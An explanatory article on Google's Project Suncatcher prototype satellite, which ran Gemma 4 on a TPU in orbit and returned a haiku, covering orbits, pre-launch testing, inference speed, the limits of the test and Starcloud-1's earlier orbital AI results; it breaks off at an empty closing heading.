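# Google's Project Suncatcher satellite and the first AI response from a TPU in orbit

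## What Project Suncatcher is trying to do

On 30 October 2026 Google announced that a prototype satellite had run Gemma 4, one of the company's AI models, in orbit and sent the model's answer, a haiku, back to Earth. Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, ran on a chip that Google normally installs in data centers. Google built the satellite with Planet, a company best known for photographing the Earth from orbit, and SpaceX launched it on 1 October.

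The flight is an early step in Project Suncatcher, a research effort to find out whether fleets of solar-powered satellites could do the work of data centers. Travis Beals, a senior director at Google, leads the project. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called the reply its "Hello World" milestone, after the tiny program used to check that a new computer system works. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, reported that the prototype generates at most one kilowatt, enough to run one of its four chips at a time. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, envisioned constellations on the scale of a gigawatt, a million times the prototype's maximum output.

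### The chips and their two jobs

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with what the user types. That procedure consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip Google designed for that arithmetic. Many other companies use Nvidia's graphics processors for the same purpose.

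Data centers use these chips both to train models and to run them, and the difference matters for a satellite. During training, the model processes a batch of data, and software measures how far its outputs were from the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. For a large model, thousands of chips share the work and have to exchange results in every round, so one slow connection can hold up all of them.

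Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. The weights stay fixed, and users' requests are largely independent of each other. A small model fits on a single chip, so a satellite flying alone can run it. Inference needs fast links between satellites only when the model is too large for one satellite's memory. The October haiku was inference with a small model on one chip, so it is evidence about the easier of the two jobs.

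### An orbit that stays in sunlight

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km, where a satellite circles the planet in roughly 90 to 130 minutes. It is cheaper to reach than higher orbits, and signals travel to and from it quickly. *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the round trip to a satellite 600 km overhead at about 4 milliseconds, compared with 240 milliseconds for one at 35,786 km, the height at which satellites orbit at the same rate as the Earth rotates. The drawback is that in most low orbits a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on every circuit and needs batteries to keep working there.

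Higher orbits get more sunlight but bring back the delay. A sun-synchronous orbit avoids this tradeoff. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's extra pull slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit around the planet's axis. Engineers can choose the orbit's height and tilt so that its plane makes one full turn a year, matching the yearly change in the Sun's direction as seen from the Earth. The orbit therefore keeps roughly the same angle to the Sun in every season.

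A dawn-dusk orbit is a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night. The ground below is near sunrise for half of each circuit and near sunset for the other half. The Sun shines on the satellite from the side, so its solar panels are almost always lit. Wang and colleagues give a typical altitude of 700 to 1,200 km, where a signal's shortest round trip to the ground takes 4.7 to 8 milliseconds. Google's example orbit is slightly lower, at 650 km.

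Those delays apply only to a user directly underneath. At midday in the tropics, the line between day and night is about a quarter of the way around the planet. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, the paper that sets out Google's plan, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) accept longer delays to some places in exchange for constant power. Wang and colleagues would add a separate network of communications satellites to relay requests and answers.

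### Why Google is looking to space

Google's argument for Project Suncatcher starts from growing demand for AI. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the energy Google's Gemini models use per query fell 33-fold in one year, but data centers' energy demand still rose rapidly because use of AI products grew faster than the savings. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said demand for AI services exceeded supply and that he expected the company to invest $180 billion to $190 billion that year.

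Supplying that demand on the ground is getting harder. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice what they use now, if governments stick to their stated policies. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) that the agency counts slow grid connections among the limits on growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centers than the grids can now support. NPR noted that local opposition to data centers is also growing in the United States.

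The agency also lists shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as constraints. Moving TPUs to orbit does not ease the first two, because a TPU needs the same memory and packaging in space as on the ground. A satellite does avoid the wait for a grid connection and the need for land and cooling water.

In exchange it gets sunlight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an estimate that a panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground. Satellites around the Earth can catch only a tiny fraction of the Sun's total output, which the paper puts at more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. The paper's claim that the dawn-dusk band has room for terawatts of computing is more informative. The agency's 2030 projection works out to an average draw of about 0.11 terawatts for all the world's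 data centers, so one terawatt in orbit would be nearly nine times as much.

Collecting solar power in space is an old idea, which the paper traces to *Reason*, a short story Isaac Asimov published in 1941. Proposals since then have had trouble getting the power down to the ground. Suncatcher would use the power in orbit to run TPUs there. Only data would have to come down, and for a text model that means a few kilobytes per answer.

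The case for Project Suncatcher depends on a forecast, which the paper states as a conditional in its opening sentence: if AI is a "foundational general-purpose technology", then demand for computing and energy should keep growing. The researchers then imagine a future in which most AI computation happens in space, and work backward to what someone would have to build first. A reader who expects efficiency to catch up with use, or power grids to catch up with demand from data centers, can accept every figure about sunlight and still see no need for the satellites.

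The grid shortage is a problem of the next few years, but Beals, who leads Suncatcher, does not expect computing in orbit to be cheaper than computing on the ground within five years. "I think it will take longer than that," he told NPR. He also expects data centers on the ground to keep most of the work for a long time. His estimate puts any cost advantage after 2030, although me-too competitors and investors see Suncatcher as an answer to today's grid queues.

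### Many small satellites

The paper's design spreads the data center over many satellites, each small enough to launch in one piece. Each satellite would carry solar panels and TPUs, with heat pipes and radiators to remove the chips' heat, and would exchange data with its neighbors by laser. NPR reports that the plan is to put dozens of chips on each satellite.

The satellites would fly much closer together than those of any existing constellation. In the paper's worked example, 81 of them stay within 1 km of a central point, and the distance between neighbors varies between roughly 100 and 200 meters as they orbit. They would fly this close because they exchange data by laser. A laser beam widens as it travels, so a nearby receiver catches more of the light and can take in more data per second. Without very fast links, the satellites could each answer small queries but could not train a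 large model together.

Other engineers have proposed building one huge structure instead, far too big for any current or planned rocket to carry in one piece. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant that such a structure has less need of high-performance links between satellites, but they reject it because people or robots would have to assemble it in orbit. It would also have more difficulty avoiding debris, and it would need a frame strong enough to hold it together, which would add weight that does no computing. Separate satellites need no assembly, and an operator can add capacity by launching more of them.

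Wang and colleagues also prefer a formation, partly because it is easier to maintain. Chips age quickly, and the operator can replace old satellites with ones that have better hardware while the rest keep working. If debris hits one satellite, the others can take over its work, and the operator has to replace only that one.

Splitting the computer among many satellites avoids having to build one large structure, but the satellites must exchange data and fly as a cluster, and Google has not yet tried either in orbit. Large systems would also need many satellites. Wang and colleagues mention a satellite proposed by SpaceX that would supply 120 kilowatts to its computers, about as much as a rack of Nvidia processors draws. At that size, a gigawatt would take more than 8,000 satellites, or about a hundred clusters like the one in Google's example. Beals suggests that constellations this big may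 need a different kind of satellite that combines the panels, chips and cooling in a single unit.

### From announcement to first flight

The project has been public for about a year, and its first mission has changed along the way.

- 4 November 2025: Google's *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025) introduced the project, and the research paper came out the same day. Google planned to launch two prototypes with Planet by early 2027, to test the chips in orbit and the laser link between the satellites.
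- 3 April 2026: Writing in Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) still gave 2027 as the year of the first prototype.
- 24 September 2026: Beals (2026), in *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space*, explained how the team was preparing the hardware and cooling the chips. By now the first mission was a single satellite, a week from launch.
- 1 October 2026: The satellite reached orbit on Transporter-18, a SpaceX flight that many customers share, as Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced.
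- 30 October 2026: Google announced the first response.
- 19 November 2026: Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, said that Google had chosen its New Glenn rocket for a larger mission. The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) gives the target as the first quarter of 2029. The rocket will carry several satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as one rack in an ordinary data center.
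- 2027 (planned): Two more satellites are due to test the laser link, before the New Glenn flight.

The first launch came a few months ahead of the original deadline, with one satellite instead of two. A single satellite can't test a link between satellites, so that test moved to the 2027 pair. Beals came close to explaining why when he told NPR that the October satellite was "a very minimal test" to make sure that the chips can run in space. Stanciuc reported that the pair will follow if the chips hold up. Google probably wanted to know whether the chips work before spending money on connecting them, but this is an inference from the order of the tests.

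The schedule leaves little time to learn from the first satellite. Google hopes to operate it for a year, until October 2027. Some radiation damage builds up slowly, but a pair launching in 2027 will probably need its final hardware before the year of measurements ends.

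## Building, testing and launching the prototype

Google supplied the prototype's computer, and Planet built the satellite that carries it. When Planet announced the partnership, it said it would also operate the satellite, so its engineers look after the spacecraft while Google runs the experiments on the TPUs.

Planet used a standard satellite platform, called a bus, which provides what almost any satellite needs: solar panels, batteries, radios, a flight computer and the equipment that keeps the satellite pointing the right way. The customer's own hardware is the payload, here the TPUs and the host computer that controls them. Planet is using the same bus for Owl, which Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding* describes as a group of satellites for monitoring broad areas of the Earth. Google avoided designing a spacecraft from scratch, and Planet gets flight experience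 with a bus it needs for its main business.

The shared bus also limits the experiment. A camera satellite doesn't need the many kilowatts that a rack of AI chips draws, which probably explains why the prototype generates so little power. The bus is fairly new, since Planet is still working to bring Owl into service, so if the satellite fails early, the TPUs may not be the cause.

### Four chips and one kilowatt

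The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator, according to NPR, and carries four TPUs. Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) also gives four. Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) puts dozens of TPUs on each satellite, but Google plans that number for later satellites.

It is less certain which generation of TPU flew. Information Age names Trillium, Google's sixth generation, as the building block for future data centers in orbit, and Google's researchers used Trillium for the radiation tests in their 2025 paper. Flying the same chip would let them compare results from orbit with results from the ground. Trillium is therefore the most likely candidate, though neither fact proves it is on board.

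The chips seem to have gone into orbit in much the same form as Google uses on the ground. *太空里也能跑AI？* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, mentions engineers switching on a "TPU tray". In a data center, a tray is a flat unit that holds several chips and slides into a rack.

In orbit, the tray shares one kilowatt of power, about what a toaster uses, with everything else on the satellite, and the chips take turns running in short bursts. Stanciuc and IT之家 say each burst lasts about 20 minutes, while NPR, reporting on launch day, said 15. Stanciuc attributes the limit to power, NPR attributes it to heat, and IT之家 mentions both.

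### Testing for launch and vacuum

Beals says people who hear about Suncatcher assume there must be a reason it won't work. "The first thing we tried to do is to find that reason," he said, according to Information Age. Before the flight, the team looked for it by shaking the satellite, putting it in a vacuum chamber and, separately, running chips in a proton beam to imitate radiation.

The shaking imitates the launch to low Earth orbit, which takes about 10 minutes. According to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026), the spacecraft as a whole experiences up to 10 times the force of gravity (10 g), while single components such as the TPUs can experience 50 to 100 g. Information Age reports only the 100 g figure.

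The difference comes from resonance. Every structure vibrates most easily at certain frequencies, and small pushes repeated at one of them build up into a large motion, as on a playground swing. A circuit board held at its edges can flex in the middle, so a chip there may shake far harder than the frame around the board. A chip vibrating 500 times a second reaches 100 g while moving only a tenth of a millimeter to either side.

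The 10 g load can't have lasted long, although Rojas calls it "sustained". A rocket accelerating at 10 g would reach orbital speed in about 80 seconds instead of 10 minutes. The figure makes more sense as a peak that the satellite had to be strong enough to withstand.

The team shook the satellite along all three axes, at the frequencies a rocket produces. They tested each direction because a board that is stiff along its length may still bend up and down. Vibration can loosen screws, work connectors free and crack solder joints, including the thousands of tiny ones that join an AI chip's package to the board. A cracked joint is not always obvious, so engineers commonly run the electronics before and after the test. They also check whether the structure still resonates at the same frequencies, because a shift suggests that something has come loose.

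The team tested the prototype in a thermal vacuum chamber, a sealed tank in which pumps remove the air while the equipment is exposed to extreme heat and cold. A Google photograph published by NPR shows the prototype during this test. The test reveals parts that unexpectedly depend on air for cooling. On a laboratory bench, even a component with no fan loses some heat to the surrounding air. In a vacuum, a minor part of the power supply may overheat because nobody thought to connect it to the cooling system.

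Temperature swings also strain the joints between silicon, solder, circuit board and metal, because these materials expand by different amounts when they warm up. A joint that cracked during the vibration test may still conduct electricity at room temperature but lose contact in the cold, so running both tests can find faults that either would miss alone. The vacuum also draws vapor out of some glues and plastics. On a satellite, that vapor can settle on lenses or solar panels and dim them.

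### A shared rocket

A Falcon 9 lifted off at 11:32 a.m. Pacific time on 1 October from Space Launch Complex 4 East at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, according to NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026). The agency had helped fund or support three small spacecraft on the flight. Wall (2026), in *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today*, put the total at 130 payloads.

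Transporter flights are rideshares, on which each customer pays for only part of the launch. This suits a prototype the size of a refrigerator, which would leave most of a Falcon 9 empty if launched on its own. In return, customers accept the date and orbit that SpaceX chooses, and their satellites must fit the space and withstand the loads that SpaceX specifies.

Transporter flights usually go to sun-synchronous orbits, because many of their customers photograph the Earth. A satellite in such an orbit passes over each place at about the same solar time, so shadows look similar in every picture. Google's plan needs a dawn-dusk orbit, but photographers generally prefer mid-morning or early afternoon, because the light at dawn is poor and the shadows are long.

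### The orbit it probably reached

NPR reported, and Rojas repeated, that the satellite would be in a sun-synchronous orbit with its panels almost never in shade. This describes a dawn-dusk orbit, but the launch time suggests a different one.

A rocket can enter a sun-synchronous orbit efficiently only when the Earth's rotation carries the launch pad through the orbit's plane. The solar time at the pad is then close to the solar time on the ground below the satellite when it passes over. A rocket bound for a dawn-dusk orbit therefore launches at around six in the morning or evening.

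The Falcon 9 launched at 11:32 local time, which was about 10:30 in solar time at Vandenberg's longitude. Rockets to these orbits fly south and slightly west from Vandenberg, so the solar time where they cross the equator is about 20 minutes earlier. The satellite should therefore cross the equator a little after ten in the morning on one side of the Earth and a little after ten at night on the other. In such an orbit, it would spend about a third of each orbital period, or just over half an hour, in the Earth's shadow.

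The satellite could not have moved to a dawn-dusk orbit by the end of October. Turning its orbital plane that far with thrusters would take about as much change in speed as reaching orbit. An operator can also let the plane drift slowly by flying higher or lower than the target orbit, but a turn this large would probably take more than a year. NPR's description fits the constellations Google hopes to build better than it fits the prototype. Stanciuc also reports that Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, said the model ran on stored solar energy. This is expected, since the satellite relies on batteries for part of every orbit.

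The prototype therefore cannot show how a satellite performs in nearly constant sunlight. But its joints and materials get a tougher test than those of a dawn-dusk satellite would, because it goes from sunlight into shadow and back about 15 times a day, or more than 5,000 times a year.

The prototype's altitude is harder to determine. Information Age gives 800 km, while Google's 2025 paper used 650 km for a hypothetical cluster of 81 satellites, not for the prototype. The 800 km figure is doubtful because it comes from the same article that has dozens of TPUs on each satellite, and because Transporter flights have usually released satellites at roughly 500 to 600 km. The prototype would have to use its own thrusters to climb from there to 800 km.

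Published tracking data or the satellite's radio license could show its altitude. Between 550 and 800 km, a higher orbit generally exposes chips to more of the protons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, so a year at 800 km would be a harsher test than a year at 550 km. Predicting how long TPUs will last in another orbit therefore requires knowing which orbit these chips flew in.

### Three weeks of checks

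By the day after the launch, Google had confirmed contact with the satellite and said it was operating as expected, according to Xinhua. The next stage was commissioning, the step-by-step process of bringing a satellite's systems into service. NPR had reported in advance that Planet would get the satellite running and Google would then start up and test the TPUs.

Operators need reliable power, pointing and radio contact before they switch on anything that uses a lot of electricity. Satellites often tumble slowly after leaving the rocket, and their solar panels may not face the Sun until the tumbling stops. A ground antenna can communicate with a satellite in low orbit for only a few minutes at a time, so even a simple check may have to wait for the next pass.

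IT之家 reports that the team then switched on the host computer and the TPU tray and completed some early machine-learning tests. The TPU needs the host to load the model's weights into its memory, send it instructions and collect the results. Starting one part at a time also makes faults easier to find, because if the host works but the tray doesn't respond, engineers know to check the tray.

Stanciuc reports that the checks took about three weeks, and a Google spokesperson said the satellite was working normally. By then the mission had shown that at least one TPU had survived the launch, along with its memory, power supply and connections to the host.

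### A year with four chips

Beals fairly describes the mission as "a very minimal test". The planned year in orbit can reveal a serious design flaw, such as a chip that overheats in every burst or a board that fails after a few hundred trips through the Earth's shadow. Finding such a flaw with one small satellite is much cheaper than finding it with a cluster.

The mission can provide much less evidence about reliability, because it is testing only four chips. Suppose each chip had a 50% chance of failing within a year, a disastrous rate for a data center that no technician can visit. If the failures were independent, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four would survive the year. Four working chips next October would therefore be encouraging, but the failure rate could still be far too high for a business.

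The chips would not fail independently, because they share the satellite's power and cooling. A single power or cooling fault could stop all four without showing how long a TPU lasts in orbit. The chips also take turns running, so none will get close to a year of continuous use. To estimate how often chips fail, Google will need to run many more of them in orbit, for much longer at a time.

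## Sending the first prompt and judging the reply

After three weeks of checks, Google's engineers asked the satellite for a poem. In his 30 October announcement, Beals dated the exchange only to "this week", which places it about four weeks after launch. According to a post on X by Sundar Pichai, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Google's Project Suncatcher Achieves Major Milestone* (2026), the team sent a command to orbit, started up a TPU, ran the prompt and received the answer on the ground.

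### From the ground to orbit and back

Engineers had loaded Gemma 4 onto the satellite before launch, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026). Uploading it afterwards would have been slow. A model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, and the radio link up to a satellite is often much slower than the link down because operators mostly send short commands. At one megabit per second, the upload would take almost 18 hours of radio contact. A ground antenna gets only a few minutes of contact per pass, so the upload would need more than 130 passes.

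Google sent a short prompt while the satellite was passing over a ground station. Stanciuc, citing Thomas Claburn's report in The Register, says it asked for a haiku written from the perspective of a TPU orbiting the Earth.

The satellite's host computer first loads the model's weights into the TPU's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The TPU calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a special token that ends the answer.

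The reply reached the ground as the satellite flew over Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands about 78 degrees north:

> Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core.

Svalbard is a popular place for satellite antennas because satellites in near-polar orbits pass close to the pole every time they circle the Earth. An antenna in Svalbard can reach such a satellite on almost every orbit, while one near the equator can reach it only a few times a day.

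The published accounts don't make clear whether the prompt was sent and the poem returned during the same pass. One pass could have been enough if the TPU was ready in time. Otherwise the satellite may have stored the poem until it next came within range of an antenna, perhaps an hour and a half later. The exchange is therefore little guide to how long a customer would wait for an answer from orbit.

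### The haiku and the prompts that followed

The poem follows the traditional English pattern of five, seven and five syllables. It also answers the prompt, since "my core" makes sense only if a chip is speaking. But the model did not observe the blue marble it describes. Gemma 4 was prompted to write as a TPU in orbit, and the same model on a laptop could have produced the same lines.

The team next asked for limericks about space and reports on the state of the satellite's systems. Hüber (2026), in *Projekt Suncatcher*, describes the reports as telemetry, the temperatures, voltages and other readings that a spacecraft sends to its operators.

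A language model can't read its hardware's sensors directly. To report a chip's temperature correctly, it needs other software on the satellite to put the reading into its prompt. Without that reading, it may produce a plausible number with no measurement behind it. If the reports contained real measurements, the engineers could check them against the satellite's regular telemetry. That would make the reports a stricter test than the haiku, which can't be checked against a measurement.

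Reports like these may also have a practical use. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes tests by Satlyt, a company working on AI software for satellites. Satlyt introduced common software errors into an image-processing program, then had Gemma diagnose them from the logs. In one case, Gemma turned 1,319 bytes of raw error messages into a 469-byte explanation with a recommended action. Shorter messages leave more of a satellite's brief pass over a ground station for other data, and an operator can act on them sooner.

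### How little work the poem required

A satellite 600 km up that passes straight over an antenna is above the horizon for about 13 minutes. Hills, buildings and the thicker air near the horizon interfere with the signal, so operators often communicate only while the satellite is more than about 10 degrees up, which lasts eight or nine minutes. Passes off to one side are shorter, and a higher orbit makes passes slightly longer.

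The haiku is 71 bytes as plain text, including the line breaks. Hüber's version ends with a sparkle emoji, which brings it to 75. Even at 9,600 bits per second, a common speed for hobbyists' satellites, 75 bytes take about a sixteenth of a second to send. A radio at that speed could send the poem more than 7,000 times in eight minutes. Planet's satellites need far faster radios because they send photographs to Earth.

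Computing speed is harder to estimate, because news reports name the model only as Gemma 4, which Google publishes in several sizes. The whole model must fit in one chip's memory, because the satellite can power only one chip at a time. A Trillium TPU, the most likely type on board, has 32 gigabytes. The version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights would need about 62 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so Google could have flown it only in compressed form. A smaller version would be the easier choice for a first test.

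Fortunately, the exact version hardly affects the answer. To produce one token, the chip has to read nearly all of an ordinary model's weights from memory, and for a single user this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. The minimum time per token is therefore the size of the model divided by the speed of the memory. Trillium reads about 1,600 gigabytes per second:

- A model of 8 gigabytes needs 8 ÷ 1,600 seconds, or 5 milliseconds, per token. The haiku is about 20 tokens long, so it would take a tenth of a second.
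- A model that filled all 32 gigabytes would need 20 milliseconds per token, or 0.4 seconds for the haiku.

Real software doesn't reach the memory's full speed, so the true time was probably longer. In its tests, Satlyt measured a slower rate of 23 to 25 tokens per second, at which the haiku would take a little under a second. Starting the computer and loading the weights almost certainly took much longer than writing the poem.

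The arithmetic units were used even less than the memory. Producing one token with a 4-billion-weight model takes about 8 billion multiplications and additions, and Trillium's peak speed is about 918 trillion a second. The calculations would take less than 0.2% of the 5 milliseconds, leaving the arithmetic units idle for the rest while data arrived from memory. Data centers avoid this waste by answering many users at once, so the chip uses each weight many times per read. A TPU serving many users does far more arithmetic, and gets hotter, than one writing a single haiku.

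### What a correct answer can prove

The haiku is good evidence that the whole chain works. The satellite's radio had to receive the prompt, and the host computer had to start and find an intact copy of the model. The host had to communicate with the TPU, whose processor and memory had to carry out billions of operations in the right order. The text then had to get back to the radio and down to the ground. A serious fault at any of these points would probably have produced silence, an error message or gibberish.

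The parts had never worked together in orbit, and a launch can cause faults that tests on the ground miss. A sensible reply rules out many such faults in the chip that produced it, but not in the other three, since the poem needed only one chip.

Smaller errors could easily escape notice. If radiation changed one of the model's billions of weights, the change would most likely have no visible effect, though in rare cases it might replace "silent" with "quiet". A reader couldn't tell, because a haiku has no single correct answer.

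Engineers can make the check much stricter by setting the software to pick the most probable token every time, instead of partly at random as language models usually do. With the same prompt, weights, software and type of chip, a TPU on the ground should then produce essentially the same text as the one in orbit, so any difference would be a reason to look for a fault. Google could do this with the haiku prompt, but thousands of longer prompts would make a better test.

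The number of attempts also matters, because a system that failed nine times out of ten would still have a 10% chance of answering its first prompt correctly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one reply in 1,000 goes wrong, Google would need about 3,000 correct replies in a row. The prototype could easily produce that many. At 25 tokens per second, 3,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take three hours and 20 minutes, or ten runs of 20 minutes. Google would have to spread the runs over many orbits, because radiation varies from place to place.

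It would also have to count failed attempts, which any estimate of reliability needs to include. Pichai called the haiku the "first complete response", so earlier attempts may have returned only part of an answer. A few such failures would be unremarkable in the first weeks of a mission.

Three other things are out of reach for a single short answer, however carefully engineers check it:

- **Endurance.** The chip spent perhaps a second generating text. A commercial satellite would have to work almost continuously for years, and this one has to stop after 15 to 20 minutes.
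- **Useful throughput.** Customers pay for the total number of tokens a system produces, usually for many people at once. One user and one poem don't show how many tokens the satellite could deliver in a day.
- **Cost.** A TPU produces the same haiku whether its satellite cost $1 million or $100 million.

### "Hello World" and "viability"

As 新智元 points out, the words a "Hello World" program displays are useless except to show that the system runs. Google's label fits the October test well, because the poem also has little practical value beyond showing that the system runs.

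Information Age quotes a bolder line from Beals: "our chips have officially earned their space wings." This is premature. The chips had survived the launch and at least one had worked, but Google had not yet begun its planned tests of how heat and radiation affect them.

Information Age went much further, reporting that Google had "confirmed the viability of running large-scale AI data centres in space". The haiku can't support that claim, because the October test involved one satellite and 75 bytes of data, while a large-scale data center in Google's design consists of many satellites exchanging enormous amounts of data by laser.

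Google had made a weaker claim a year earlier, based on research on the ground. According to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025), the company concluded that neither physics nor "insurmountable economic barriers" ruled out the idea. It also named three engineering problems it still had to solve: controlling heat, sending large amounts of data to and from the ground, and keeping the satellites reliable in orbit.

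The haiku resolves none of the three. Sending a few dozen bytes doesn't test a fast connection to the ground, and a second of computing provides little evidence of reliability. The chip did stay cool enough to finish, but writing one short text is among the lightest jobs a TPU can do.

The mistake may come from Beals's remark, which Information Age also quotes, that the team looked for a reason Suncatcher wouldn't work, "and it turns out that it is possible". "Possible" is a fair summary of the ground research, but "viable" would mean that the satellites can do useful work for long enough and at a price someone will pay. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, was more careful before the haiku. Rojas reports him saying that the idea sounds "very sci-fi" but that researchers have already proved much of the technology. Engineers still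 have to turn that research into a reliable system.

### Was it a very expensive poem?

Several journalists made fun of the result. Claburn's report for The Register called it "a very expensive haiku". Information Age captioned a photograph of the celebrating team with a joke about the "most complex and expensive haiku ever written", in the same article that declared large data centers in space viable. The French programmers' site Developpez.com was more serious. Its article *Le premier satellite de datacenter de Google est opérationnel* reports that some observers consider the demonstration too expensive, and its headline describes running an AI model for 20 minutes to write a three-line poem.

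Twenty minutes is the longest a TPU can run before it has to stop, not the time it took to write the poem, which was about a second. Even at the speed Satlyt measured, a chip could write more than 1,300 haiku in one run.

Most of the expense has little to do with the poem. Google paid for a satellite that it hopes to operate for a year, mainly to test the chips against heat and radiation. Once the satellite was in orbit, prompting it for a haiku cost almost nothing. The satellite would look like a waste of money if it had failed the next day, or if Google could have learned as much from cheaper tests on the ground.

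Starting with a short prompt also makes a failure easier to diagnose. When a complicated test fails, engineers may not know whether the cause is the memory, the software, the power supply or the heat. A short prompt uses all the main parts but puts little strain on any of them, so a failure would have pointed to a basic fault in the system. The haiku was the next small step after the early machine-learning tests that Google had run during commissioning.

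A numerical answer would have served the engineers just as well and been easier to check, since a problem like multiplying two numbers has one right answer. Google probably chose a poem because people would repeat it. The company joked that its TPU had phoned home, like the alien in the film *E.T.*, and Elon Musk, whose company launched the satellite, replied "Cool" to Pichai's post, as 新智元 reports. The exchange was partly publicity, but it was still a real test.

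新智元 jokes that calling this satellite a data center in space is like hanging a sign for a cosmic business center over a corner shop. Large AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts, hundreds of thousands of times the prototype's maximum output. Google describes the satellite as a prototype, so the joke applies better to headlines such as Information Age's, which announced the "first AI data centre" in orbit.

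The same article nevertheless treats the electricity used to write the poem as significant, because the satellite generated all of it without a connection to a power grid on Earth. That is an odd thing to celebrate, since satellites have run on solar panels since 1958. Suncatcher needs far more power per satellite, at a low enough weight and price, and engineers can learn almost nothing about that from a haiku that took about a second to write.

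## Checking the claim to be first: Starcloud-1, Reason-1 and other AI in orbit

Beals called the haiku the "first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit". This is almost certainly true, but the haiku was not the first AI response from orbit. About ten months earlier, a startup called Starcloud had received answers from one of Google's own AI models, running on an Nvidia chip in orbit.

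### How the wording narrows the claim

The claim would be false if "TPU" were replaced with "chip", because the Nvidia H100 on Starcloud's satellite is also a data center chip.

The phrase "data center class" excludes Google's Edge TPU, a tiny chip that draws about 2 watts and is made for cameras and other small devices. NASA engineers have built Edge TPUs into an experimental computer card for small satellites. Without the qualifier, Google would have had to show that no Edge TPU had ever produced an AI result in space.

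The other words in the claim matter less. "AI response" suggests text written in reply to a prompt, which excludes older satellites that used AI only to sort pictures. But AI on Starcloud's satellite had already written such replies. "In orbit" excludes Google's tests on the ground.

Google could hardly have made a broader claim, because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had publicly congratulated Starcloud on its result. Starcloud displays his message on its website.

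Google also had little competition to be first with a TPU, since it designs the chips and Starcloud, SpaceX and Cowboy Space have all chosen Nvidia's. The result is still useful to Google's engineers because a TPU has different circuits and packaging from an H100, so one chip's survival is weak evidence that the other will survive. But Starcloud had already shown in 2025 that a data center chip can answer a prompt from orbit.

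### What Starcloud-1 did

Starcloud-1 launched on 2 November 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* describes a single H100 in a package about the size and weight of a dorm-room refrigerator. According to Payload, a space-industry news site, Starcloud-1 was one of 18 payloads on Bandwagon-4, a SpaceX rideshare from Cape Canaveral to a mid-inclination orbit that regularly takes it through the Earth's shadow.

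In December Starcloud announced that the H100 had run an already trained model and trained a second one. The first model opened one of its earliest messages with "Greetings, earthlings". According to AI News' *Nvidia backed startup trains AI model in space advancing orbital data centers*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, said that people could query the satellite and get answers as sophisticated as those from a chatbot on Earth.

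Starcloud also describes the satellite as the first spacecraft to train a large language model. It used nanoGPT, a compact program for training small models written by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Google has not reported training anything on its prototype, so Starcloud was ahead on training, which is harder than running a model.

The size of the lead is unclear, because "training nanoGPT" can mean very different amounts of work. The program's beginner's example, a model that learns to imitate Shakespeare one letter at a time, takes about three minutes to train on one chip of the generation before the H100. Reproducing GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019, with the same program takes about four days on eight of those chips. Starcloud doesn't specify the size of its model or how long the training took. The work ran on one chip, without links to others.

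Starcloud's page about the satellite has praise from Hassabis, Karpathy and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, but no measurements, such as the satellite's power, the length of a run, the chip's temperature or the number of errors. As a rough estimate, running an H100 at full speed would take power on about the same scale as Google's one kilowatt, since the chip can draw up to 350 or 700 watts, depending on the version.

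These gaps matter because Starcloud had an 11-month head start in collecting the evidence about heat and radiation that Google now wants. A log of how many hours the H100 ran and how often it failed would be more useful to other engineers than either company's first message.

AI News also reports that Starcloud expects its satellites to work for five years, about as long as it expects Nvidia's chips to last in orbit. Starcloud made this estimate with almost no flight data, because its only satellite had been in space for little more than a month.

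Starcloud planned to launch its next satellite, Starcloud-2, in October 2026 with several H100s and chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Payload describes it as the company's first commercial satellite, offering customers access around the clock. Whether it launched on schedule is unknown.

### Gemma or Gemini?

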